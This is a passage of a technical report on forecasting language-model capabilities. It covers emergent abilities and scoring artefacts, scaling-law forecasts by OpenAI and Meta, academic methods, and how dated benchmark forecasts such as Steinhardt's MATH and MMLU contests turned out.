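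Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can ask a language model to do almost anything, so some abilities remain unknown until somebody tries the right prompt. Curve-fitting can't solve this problem, because a forecaster can only extrapolate scores on tasks that someone has thought to test.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition: an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph, performance stays close to random up to some scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

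| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

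Extrapolating GPT-3's results on the Word in Context benchmark would have wrongly predicted no progress. With one worked example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat guessing at any model size. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat guessing with much the same kind of design as GPT-3, after its developers increased training compute from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

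The table also shows that these thresholds depend on how a model is trained. Eight-digit addition appeared with about 3,500 times less compute than four- and five-digit addition, because the developers had trained the model to write out intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues also list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing while GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, although both were larger and trained with more compute. They suggest that better training data and PaLM's digit-by-digit processing of numbers may explain the difference. A forecast such as "this ability needs 10²³ FLOP" therefore holds only for a given training method.

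### How exact-match scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their main example is exact match, which gives a point only if every token in the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens completely right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

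| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens | Questions per fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 | 1,024 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 | 165 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 | 3 |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount in every row, but the exact-match score rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent, with most of the gain in the last step. On a 100-question test, the model in the top row would usually score zero and appear unable to do the task, even though it already gets half the tokens right.

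Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped as model size increased, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by the number of token changes needed to correct each answer. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

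"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that two scoring rules account for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. One is exact match, and the other gives a point only when the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. How much this proves depends on how common the two rules are in BIG-Bench as a whole. The paper also reports a more direct test on the LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. The jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities given to the options are from the truth. The paper also shows that a suitably harsh scoring rule can produce artificial jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any.

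The mechanism is real, but it can't fully explain the arithmetic results. If GPT-3's answers to three-digit sums consist of three independent digits, scores of 8 and 80 per cent imply that the chance of getting each digit right rose from 43 to 93 per cent between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. That is still a large improvement for one step up in size. None of the four models that Schaeffer's team tested has between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so there could be a bend in that range that their smooth curves don't show.

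The jump still matters even with this explanation, because someone who needs a correct sum gains little from a model that gets most of the digits right. But the explanation does make the jump predictable, at least for a forecaster who knows the per-token accuracy of the smaller models and can extrapolate it. Even then, raising that accuracy to the tenth power magnifies errors. If the forecast is 0.90, give or take 0.02, the exact-match score could be anywhere from 28 to 43 per cent.

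### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete. Many of their examples are classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and can't get partial credit. They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat, which supports the view that harsh scoring hides progress. But they couldn't tell from the loss when the scores would start to rise.

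Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found a reason for this in multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they tracked individual questions across five model families and twelve benchmarks. The probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of all possible text, rises fairly reliably with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. That share of questions fell to 40 per cent when the researchers measured the right answer's probability relative to the listed options only, and fell further when they scored by accuracy.

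The wrong options cause the drop. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.010 and the three wrong ones 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002. It picks the right answer, which has half of the total. A larger model gives the right answer 0.040, four times as much, but gives one wrong answer 0.050 and the other two 0.005 each. It gets the question wrong, with only 40 per cent of the total on the right answer. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and the loss on ordinary text doesn't provide them.

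Switching to the Brier score did not restore the relationship with compute, although in 2023 it had removed the jumps in LaMDA's scores. In the example above, the Brier score also gets worse, from 0.35 to 0.62. So a smooth scoring rule can make a graph look less abrupt without making the underlying results much easier to predict.

Some sudden changes also appear in the loss itself, so the choice of scoring rule can't explain them. Caballero and colleagues plotted the loss of their addition model against training time, averaged over more than 600 runs, and needed two breaks to describe the curve. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much better Pythia, a family of open language models, predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. The advantage rose from 0.02 nats after about 1 billion training tokens to 9.7 nats after about 2 billion. These changes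 occurred during training, not between models of different sizes, but they show that networks can acquire a specific skill quickly.

Harsh scoring and small tests probably created many of the jumps reported in 2022, so a forecaster should check for these causes first. The remaining jumps are real, and the limit that Caballero and colleagues found applies fully to them.

### Attempts to forecast emergence since 2025

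*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes several methods for predicting emergent abilities, including simpler proxy tasks on which small models already show progress. It reports evidence that these abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Its example is the addition of large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. Plotting scores against compute would not have revealed that jump in advance, because it came from a change in the prompt.

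The most promising methods avoid the limit by measuring something other than the final score. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, gave small models hints, which revealed differences between models that all score zero without help. Howe instead looked inside the network to study how small models learn to continue a repeated pattern. This ability relies on a component that develops earlier and attends to the token just before the current one. He trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point, and the ability appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps.

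The component formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the models formed the component in nearly the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). A fall in the loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe then fixed his rule before testing it on 20 new runs in two different set-ups. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them.

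He also looked for cases where the rule failed. He trained ten models that he had prevented from learning the ability, using an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. The component formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. These disappeared when the rule also required an early change in behaviour. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability, so the gap could not be a fixed number of steps. A proportional rule worked better. The ability took about 1.19 times as many steps to appear as the warning did, and this held in all five runs of a further test.

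This is still a long way off for the abilities that concern most forecasters. Howe's models were tiny, the experiments have a single author, and the method requires access to the network's internals and a known precursor. Nobody has identified the component that precedes competent scientific research, for example. The warning also comes during the training run, when the developer has already committed most of the money.

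### Forecasting without small-model runs

Caballero and colleagues warn that organizations with less compute may have less foresight, because they can't do enough training runs to fit the curves. Outsiders can use some substitutes, but only to answer narrower questions.

Open model families are the most useful. Pythia, for example, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with saved copies from different stages of training. Anyone can download them and measure the probability of each correct answer, or count partly correct answers, without training a model. This shows whether a flat score hides steady progress. If per-token accuracy is rising, the exact-match calculation above gives a rough forecast. If it is also flat, the data do not yet show any sign of a coming improvement.

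An outsider could also use the network built by Hu and colleagues, which estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Its 80 per cent ranges contained 77.6 per cent of the actual scores, close to the intended share. However, companies rarely publish the early scores it needs, and its developers tested it only on classification tasks.

A forecaster who has only published scores can fall back on averages across benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index and finds that the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The forecaster can reasonably extend that trend to predict overall progress, but can't use it to predict when a model will first be able to do a particular task.

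For a task on which every model still scores at chance, the best available forecast is a wide range of dates. The abilities in Wei's list that needed only a prompt with examples appeared between 1.3 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 190-fold range. With compute growing fourfold a year, crossing that range takes nearly four years. The true range must be wider, because the list leaves out tasks that no model could do in 2022, including dozens in BIG-Bench alone.

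## Developers' predictions of their own models before training

A developer can forecast its next model better than an outsider can, because it can train small versions with the same data, tokenizer and training method and measure any quantity it wants. OpenAI published such forecasts for GPT-4, and Meta published them for Llama 3. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but they covered only a few quantities that the companies had chosen themselves.

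### GPT-4: loss and programming problems

OpenAI could not try out many settings on a model as large as GPT-4, so it needed training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. Developing them was a large part of the project, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 was therefore predictable partly because of this work.

To predict the loss, OpenAI used a power law with a floor:

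L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss. The exponent b is negative, so the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch estimated, the largest of these models used about 2 × 10²¹, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

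OpenAI measured this loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and describes the prediction as highly accurate. It shows the fit on a graph but gives no figure for the error.

OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The formula was

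−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and the average runs over a group of problems. This time the small models had at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The report doesn't give the fitted constants, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the left-hand side is 2.0 for a model with one ten-thousandth of the target's compute and 1.4 for a model with one thousandth. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies it by 0.7, so three more increases, which reach the target's compute, give 1.4 × 0.7³, or 0.48. These values correspond to geometric mean pass rates of 14 and 25 per cent for the two small models and a forecast of 62 per cent for the large one. If the true multiplier were 0.75, the large model would score 55 per cent.

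If a model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero and the logarithm of that rate is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on the small models' results. Restricting the set this way removes the problems that small models can't yet solve, where a forecast would be most useful.

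OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, using only information available before training started. The GPT-4 technical report graphs the result for the third-easiest group of problems, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

These predictions don't directly give the usual HumanEval score, which was 67.0 per cent for GPT-4. That score is an ordinary average, while the formula predicts a geometric mean. For example, pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent on two problems have the same geometric mean as 30 per cent on both, but the ordinary averages are 50 and 30 per cent respectively.

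The report also describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking when its outcome suggests the wrong answer. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task, so extending the trend would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI doesn't report having made a forecast for this task, and cites the reversal as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict.

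### Llama 3: from compute to likelihood to accuracy

Meta wanted to predict benchmark scores for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its small models had used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast in two steps:

1. Meta fitted a straight line relating training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers on a benchmark. This is a loss measured only on those answers, so it falls as the model finds them more probable.
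2. It then fitted an S-curve relating this likelihood to accuracy.

With two steps, developers can use small models in the first fit even if those models score no better than random guessing.

Meta shows the forecast for ARC Challenge, the school science test mentioned earlier. It slightly underestimated the final model's score, after what Meta describes as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude. (From 10²² to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a 3,800-fold increase, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude.)

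That distance applies only to the first step. For the second, Meta fitted the S-curve to both the small runs and its older Llama 2 models. The largest of these had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so the curve had data much closer to the target. The Llama 2 models had a different tokenizer and different training data, so Meta was assuming that these differences would not affect how likelihood relates to accuracy.

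ARC Challenge was a fairly easy benchmark to forecast. After further training to follow instructions, Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9 per cent on it, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 94.8. Near the top of an S-curve, errors in the predicted likelihood have little effect on the predicted score. An error large enough to raise a prediction of 50 per cent to 62 would raise one of 95 per cent only to 97. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the largest model scored 51.1 per cent, would have been a harder test of forecasting.

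Meta used the same approach to choose its mix of training data, by training small models on several mixes and predicting how a large model would do on each. But results from small models don't always hold for large ones. When Meta added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of training, its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH, but its 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved.

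### Why likelihood does not determine accuracy

The second step in Meta's method doesn't follow a fixed rule because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, as Schaeffer and colleagues found in their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on every four-option question could score anything from 0 to 100 per cent. It gets a question right if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, and wrong if it puts 0.5 on one of them.

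If a model gives the right answer more than half of the probability among the listed options, it answers correctly, since no other option can have more. Below half, the result depends on how the rest is split among the wrong options. This may be one reason Meta's forecast worked. A model that scores over 90 per cent probably gives most right answers well over half of the probability, so the split matters less. The conversion from probability to accuracy should be least reliable in the middle of the range, where the S-curve is also steepest.

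Schaeffer's team explains why these effects need not average out over many questions. Shifting probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. Knowing the average probability on wrong options doesn't help much either, because the outcome of each question depends on its most probable wrong option.

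The S-curve can still fit well if the new model handles the wrong options much as the old ones did. Schaeffer and his co-authors found some regularity, in that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, perhaps because larger models learn what a plausible answer looks like. But among questions with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but don't know whether such trends would extrapolate.

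OpenAI avoided this problem by choosing HumanEval. The model writes a program and a computer runs it, so there are no listed wrong answers that the model could choose instead of the right one. But OpenAI had to collect many attempts per problem to measure low pass rates.

### Predictable averages and unpredictable tasks

Two-step forecasts have also worked in academic tests where the researchers controlled the training. For *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They wanted to predict the performance of models deliberately trained for longer than is compute-optimal under the Chinchilla law.

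They rewrote the Chinchilla formula using M, the number of training tokens per parameter. If the exponents for size and data are equal, it becomes

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half the shared exponent. Changing M changes the height of the curve but not how fast reducible loss falls with compute. A developer can therefore measure the slope on models trained in the standard way and apply it to models trained for longer. The refitted Chinchilla exponents are both close to 0.36, which makes η about 0.18. Training on 32 times the best number of tokens per parameter would then make reducible loss about 20 per cent higher than the best use of the same compute.

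Gadre and his colleagues then related loss to the average error on a set of benchmarks:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As loss falls, the error falls faster and faster, until the irreducible loss sets a limit.

Training runs totalling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP were enough to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, which took over 300 times as much compute. Predicting benchmark error required adding a larger model to the fit, which brought the total to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That fit used about a twentieth of the compute of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and predicted that model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. The researchers note that single tasks can be harder to predict.

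Bhagia, Liu and colleagues also reported good results in 2024, using a "ladder" of small models and an intermediate measure of likelihood. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues describe the ladder's fits as strong but point out that the method works only on multiple-choice questions. It isn't obvious what the intermediate measure should be for programming problems or free-form answers.

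These successes are compatible with the finding by Lourie, Hu and Cho that only 39 per cent of tasks improved smoothly and predictably, even though that finding comes from data that Gadre's team had published. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 tasks one at a time, whereas Gadre's team forecast the average of 17 tasks on which small models had already beaten chance by at least ten points.

Gadre's selection of tasks is legitimate because a developer could make it before training the large model. Only models with about 154 million parameters had to pass the threshold. But the one-point error applies only to tasks on which these small models already showed progress, just as OpenAI's accuracy in predicting HumanEval results applies only to problems that small models could sometimes solve.

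The 2025 analysis by Lourie and his co-authors also shows that the choice of text for measuring loss can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the everyday-events benchmark, the two groups performed the same at a given loss when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the models trained on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 but worse when it was measured on code.

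A relationship between loss and accuracy is therefore specific to a combination of training data, test text and task. A developer can keep all three fixed, which is a large part of its advantage. Lourie's team warns that even a developer has to check the relationship for each new set-up. They add that better techniques might overcome the problem, and that the two projects whose data they used could share biases the team missed.

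### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and his colleagues, who worked at Apple, argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good, because its errors add to those of the step before. Their alternative goes straight from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. This is close to OpenAI's formula for HumanEval. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on single problems, while Krajewski's team takes the logarithm of the average score, so a few unsolved problems don't make the result infinite.

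With only two constants, the formula produces an S-shaped curve, in which gains grow at first and then shrink. For example, if the right-hand side starts at 3 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute, accuracy rises from 5 per cent to 22, 47, 69 and then 83 per cent.

They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. For the main test, they fitted the law to runs with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much. They compared it with a broken scaling law with one bend, the kind that Caballero and colleagues proposed. The average errors on some of the 12 benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

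| Benchmark | Direct power law | Broken law |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| All 12 benchmarks | 2.0 | 2.5 |

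The direct law's average error is 4.7 per cent of the score. Each formula did better on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the table shows only that the extra constants didn't help overall, not that the simpler formula is right. Krajewski's team also reports that its law extrapolated better than two-step methods on the same data.

This test extrapolates over a much smaller increase in compute than the GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts. With compute growing fourfold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes less than a year and a half. The method also loses the main benefit of using likelihood, because the team left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. A developer whose small models all fall below that threshold would have no data to fit.

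The basic law holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues used separate terms for model size and data on the right-hand side, as in the Chinchilla formula but without a floor. They fitted this version without the largest runs or any runs with the highest ratio, and its predictions for those runs were off by an average of 1.8 points, or 6.4 per cent of the score. Without a floor, the formula implies that enough compute would bring every score to 100 per cent. Some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers, so the researchers also offer a version with a lower maximum score.

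### Learned predictors and expert solutions

Hu and colleagues use the neural network introduced earlier instead of a formula. The full version takes a task's early scores and the probabilities that the model being forecast gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to each task.

About 90 per cent of the improvement came from learning how scores usually change during training, and the rest from the token probabilities. Giving the network the average probability instead of the separate values did not help. The average omits information, because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens.

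The network learned from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of training data. When Hu's team left 13 of the 66 tasks out of its training, the network still predicted performance on them better than S-curves fitted directly to those tasks.

For a developer, the more useful test may be choosing between two runs. Given the first fifth of both, the network correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the S-curves and 50 per cent for a coin toss. A developer could use this forecast to stop the worse run early, but not to decide whether to start a run, because it requires the first fifth of the training.

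*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* bases its forecasts on how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert or a stronger model. The researchers use ten measures, such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the model was. They average each measure in eight ways, which weight the tokens differently, to produce 80 scores. These scores can differ between models that all fail the test, because a model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps.

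The researchers used the scores in three settings. First, they ranked 18 reasoning models on difficult benchmarks they had not used to choose or weight the scores. The ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. They also ranked 25 collections of training data for a one-billion-parameter model. This ranking was as accurate as one based on the benchmark scores of small models and took about 10,000 times less compute. Finally, they forecast accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

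The first two results concern rankings, which are easier to predict than scores. A ranking is enough for a developer choosing between training sets, but predicting whether the next model will pass a given threshold requires a score, and the 18-fold forecast is the relevant evidence for that. The best combination of measures also has to be learned from models and tasks with known results. The best single measure reached a correlation of only 0.54 on new tasks.

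### What outsiders can reuse

OpenAI explained how it forecast GPT-4's performance but published almost none of the numbers behind the forecasts. It withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much the small models used without an outside estimate of GPT-4's total.

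Meta published more, but its printed constants don't reproduce its stated result. Its law for the best number of training tokens is 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is training compute in FLOP. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, which leaves enough compute for roughly 600 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that the law gives 16.55 trillion tokens and 402 billion parameters. An exponent of about 0.538 would produce those figures, so the printed one may be missing a digit.

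Meta also released the finished models, so outsiders can directly measure the likelihood they assign to correct answers. But it trained the smaller ones for much longer than was compute-optimal, so a curve through the three main sizes against compute would mix the effect of scale with the effect of longer training. The formula from Gadre's team can separate the two, at least for loss, although its constants would have to come from comparable data.

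The academic studies are more useful for testing a forecasting method. Gadre et al. and Krajewski et al. both released their full results, so anyone can fit a new formula to the smaller models and compare its predictions with the larger ones. The fitted constants apply to those groups' training data and test conditions, not to the next model from OpenAI or Google.

An outsider could also run new small-scale experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* that such experiments are affordable but need more care than most researchers take. They fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one graphics chip. If data grows in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 65,000 models with 4 million.

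Finding a scaling law takes careful tuning, which means trying different values for settings such as the learning rate. With four combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. Small models need more tuning than large ones. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9 per cent came close to the best loss for the smallest models, compared with 28.1 per cent for models with 134 million parameters. An outsider who tries only a few settings may conclude that progress is unpredictable when the experiments are badly tuned.

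Lourie's team found that the way parameters were counted made little difference when predicting the loss of a larger model. Earlier work had found that differences in counting explained much of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws over how to divide compute between parameters and data. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they are about different questions.

Even with careful tuning, scaling laws can't be extrapolated far beyond the data. When the 2026 study repeated its fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the laws agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. This affected a comparison of two network designs that differed in where they placed the layers that keep the network's internal values in a stable range. One design would overtake the other at larger sizes if each had its own irreducible loss, but never if both had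 the same one.

Not knowing the training data is a harder problem for an outsider. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, but only if they were trained on the same data. An outsider can therefore learn how loss falls for models trained on public text, but can't use that to predict what a company's model will do after training on a secret mix of data.

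Outsiders also can't tell how many forecasts a developer made and didn't publish. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would do the same. If developers published such predictions in advance, outsiders could count the failures as well as the successes, even without access to the training recipe.

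## Dated benchmark forecasts and how they came out

When OpenAI and Meta forecast their own models' results, they knew how they would train the models. Someone forecasting the best score any model will reach by a given date has to allow for methods nobody has tried yet.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They covered the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

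| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50 per cent until 2025. Even that forecast seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH.

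Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, but this probably explains little of the error in their MATH forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. The June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

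Chance affected the size of the miss too. The 50.3 per cent came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the question closed. The best published score before that was 6.9 per cent, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high.

### What produced the MATH result

Minerva was PaLM with additional training on technical text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, give MATH scores for each stage of the work:

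| Model size (parameters) | PaLM | After technical training | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The technical text came from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google's team kept the formulas, which earlier collections had often stripped out. For majority voting, the largest model generated 64 solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers rarely match.

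Google trained the largest model on another 26 billion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 3 per cent of PaLM's original training compute. This raised the score by 25 points, and voting added another 17. After technical training, even the 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

No scaling curve available in 2021 would have predicted this result. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that larger models alone would not be a practical route to strong mathematical reasoning if trends continued, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. PaLM's results support their view of scale. An S-curve through its two larger versions reaches 50.3 per cent at about 900 times the size of the largest, and one through the smallest and largest versions reaches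 it at about 200 times. The forecasters underestimated the gains from better training data and a better way of choosing answers. They did not underestimate the effect of scale alone, since PaLM's own 8.8 per cent was below the Hypermind forecast.

The history of other benchmarks might have been a better guide. A commenter on Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the paper that introduced it. Researchers had tried few methods on MATH by 2021, so forecasters had reason to allow for a similar jump.

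The error on MMLU was smaller and had a different cause. Gopher scored 60.0 per cent in December 2021, already three points above the forecast, and Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training data accounted for the rest of the error. A forecaster relying on Kaplan's law in 2021 would have had no reason to expect the gain from this split.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

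In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour preparing forecasts for the following June, which he published in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). They considered MATH from several angles:

- **Possible improvements.** They listed changes that could raise Minerva's score, such as a better way of choosing among its solutions (perhaps 8 points), more technical training (about 5) and a better-trained version of PaLM (about 4). They expected only a couple of points from a larger model. If a large company tried, the median gain would be 21 points, for a score of 71 per cent.
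- **Past progress.** The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month. Continuing at that rate would bring it to 85 per cent, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump. At 60 per cent of the old rate, the score would be 71.
- **Publication rates.** Six leading language models had appeared since the start of 2019. From this and a guess about how often researchers publish work on mathematics, Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12 per cent.

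He also took account of the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and settled on a median of 73 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from 55 to 90. The result was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. His median for MMLU was 82 per cent, and the result was at the 66th percentile.

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he also checked his reasoning. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with extra training on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics. He had identified most sources of improvement, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data and had not considered that the next record holder might use much less mathematical text than Minerva. These two oversights pushed his forecast in opposite directions.

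The result also depended on the contest's rules. The same research project had a method for choosing among solutions that would have added about 10 points and brought the score close to 80 per cent, but Steinhardt disqualified it because its training data broke the rules. Two successful forecasts are a short record, as he acknowledged, but they suggest that listing specific improvements can work for forecasts one year ahead, when many of the methods that will matter have already appeared.

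### Observational scaling laws

Forecasters usually can't train a series of models themselves, and a single developer's published series has too few sizes for a reliable fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore combined public models from many developers. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for many models. They used 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. A family is a series of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes.
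2. Reduce the scores to a few capability measures with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best separate the models. One combination, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Three accounted for about 97 per cent.
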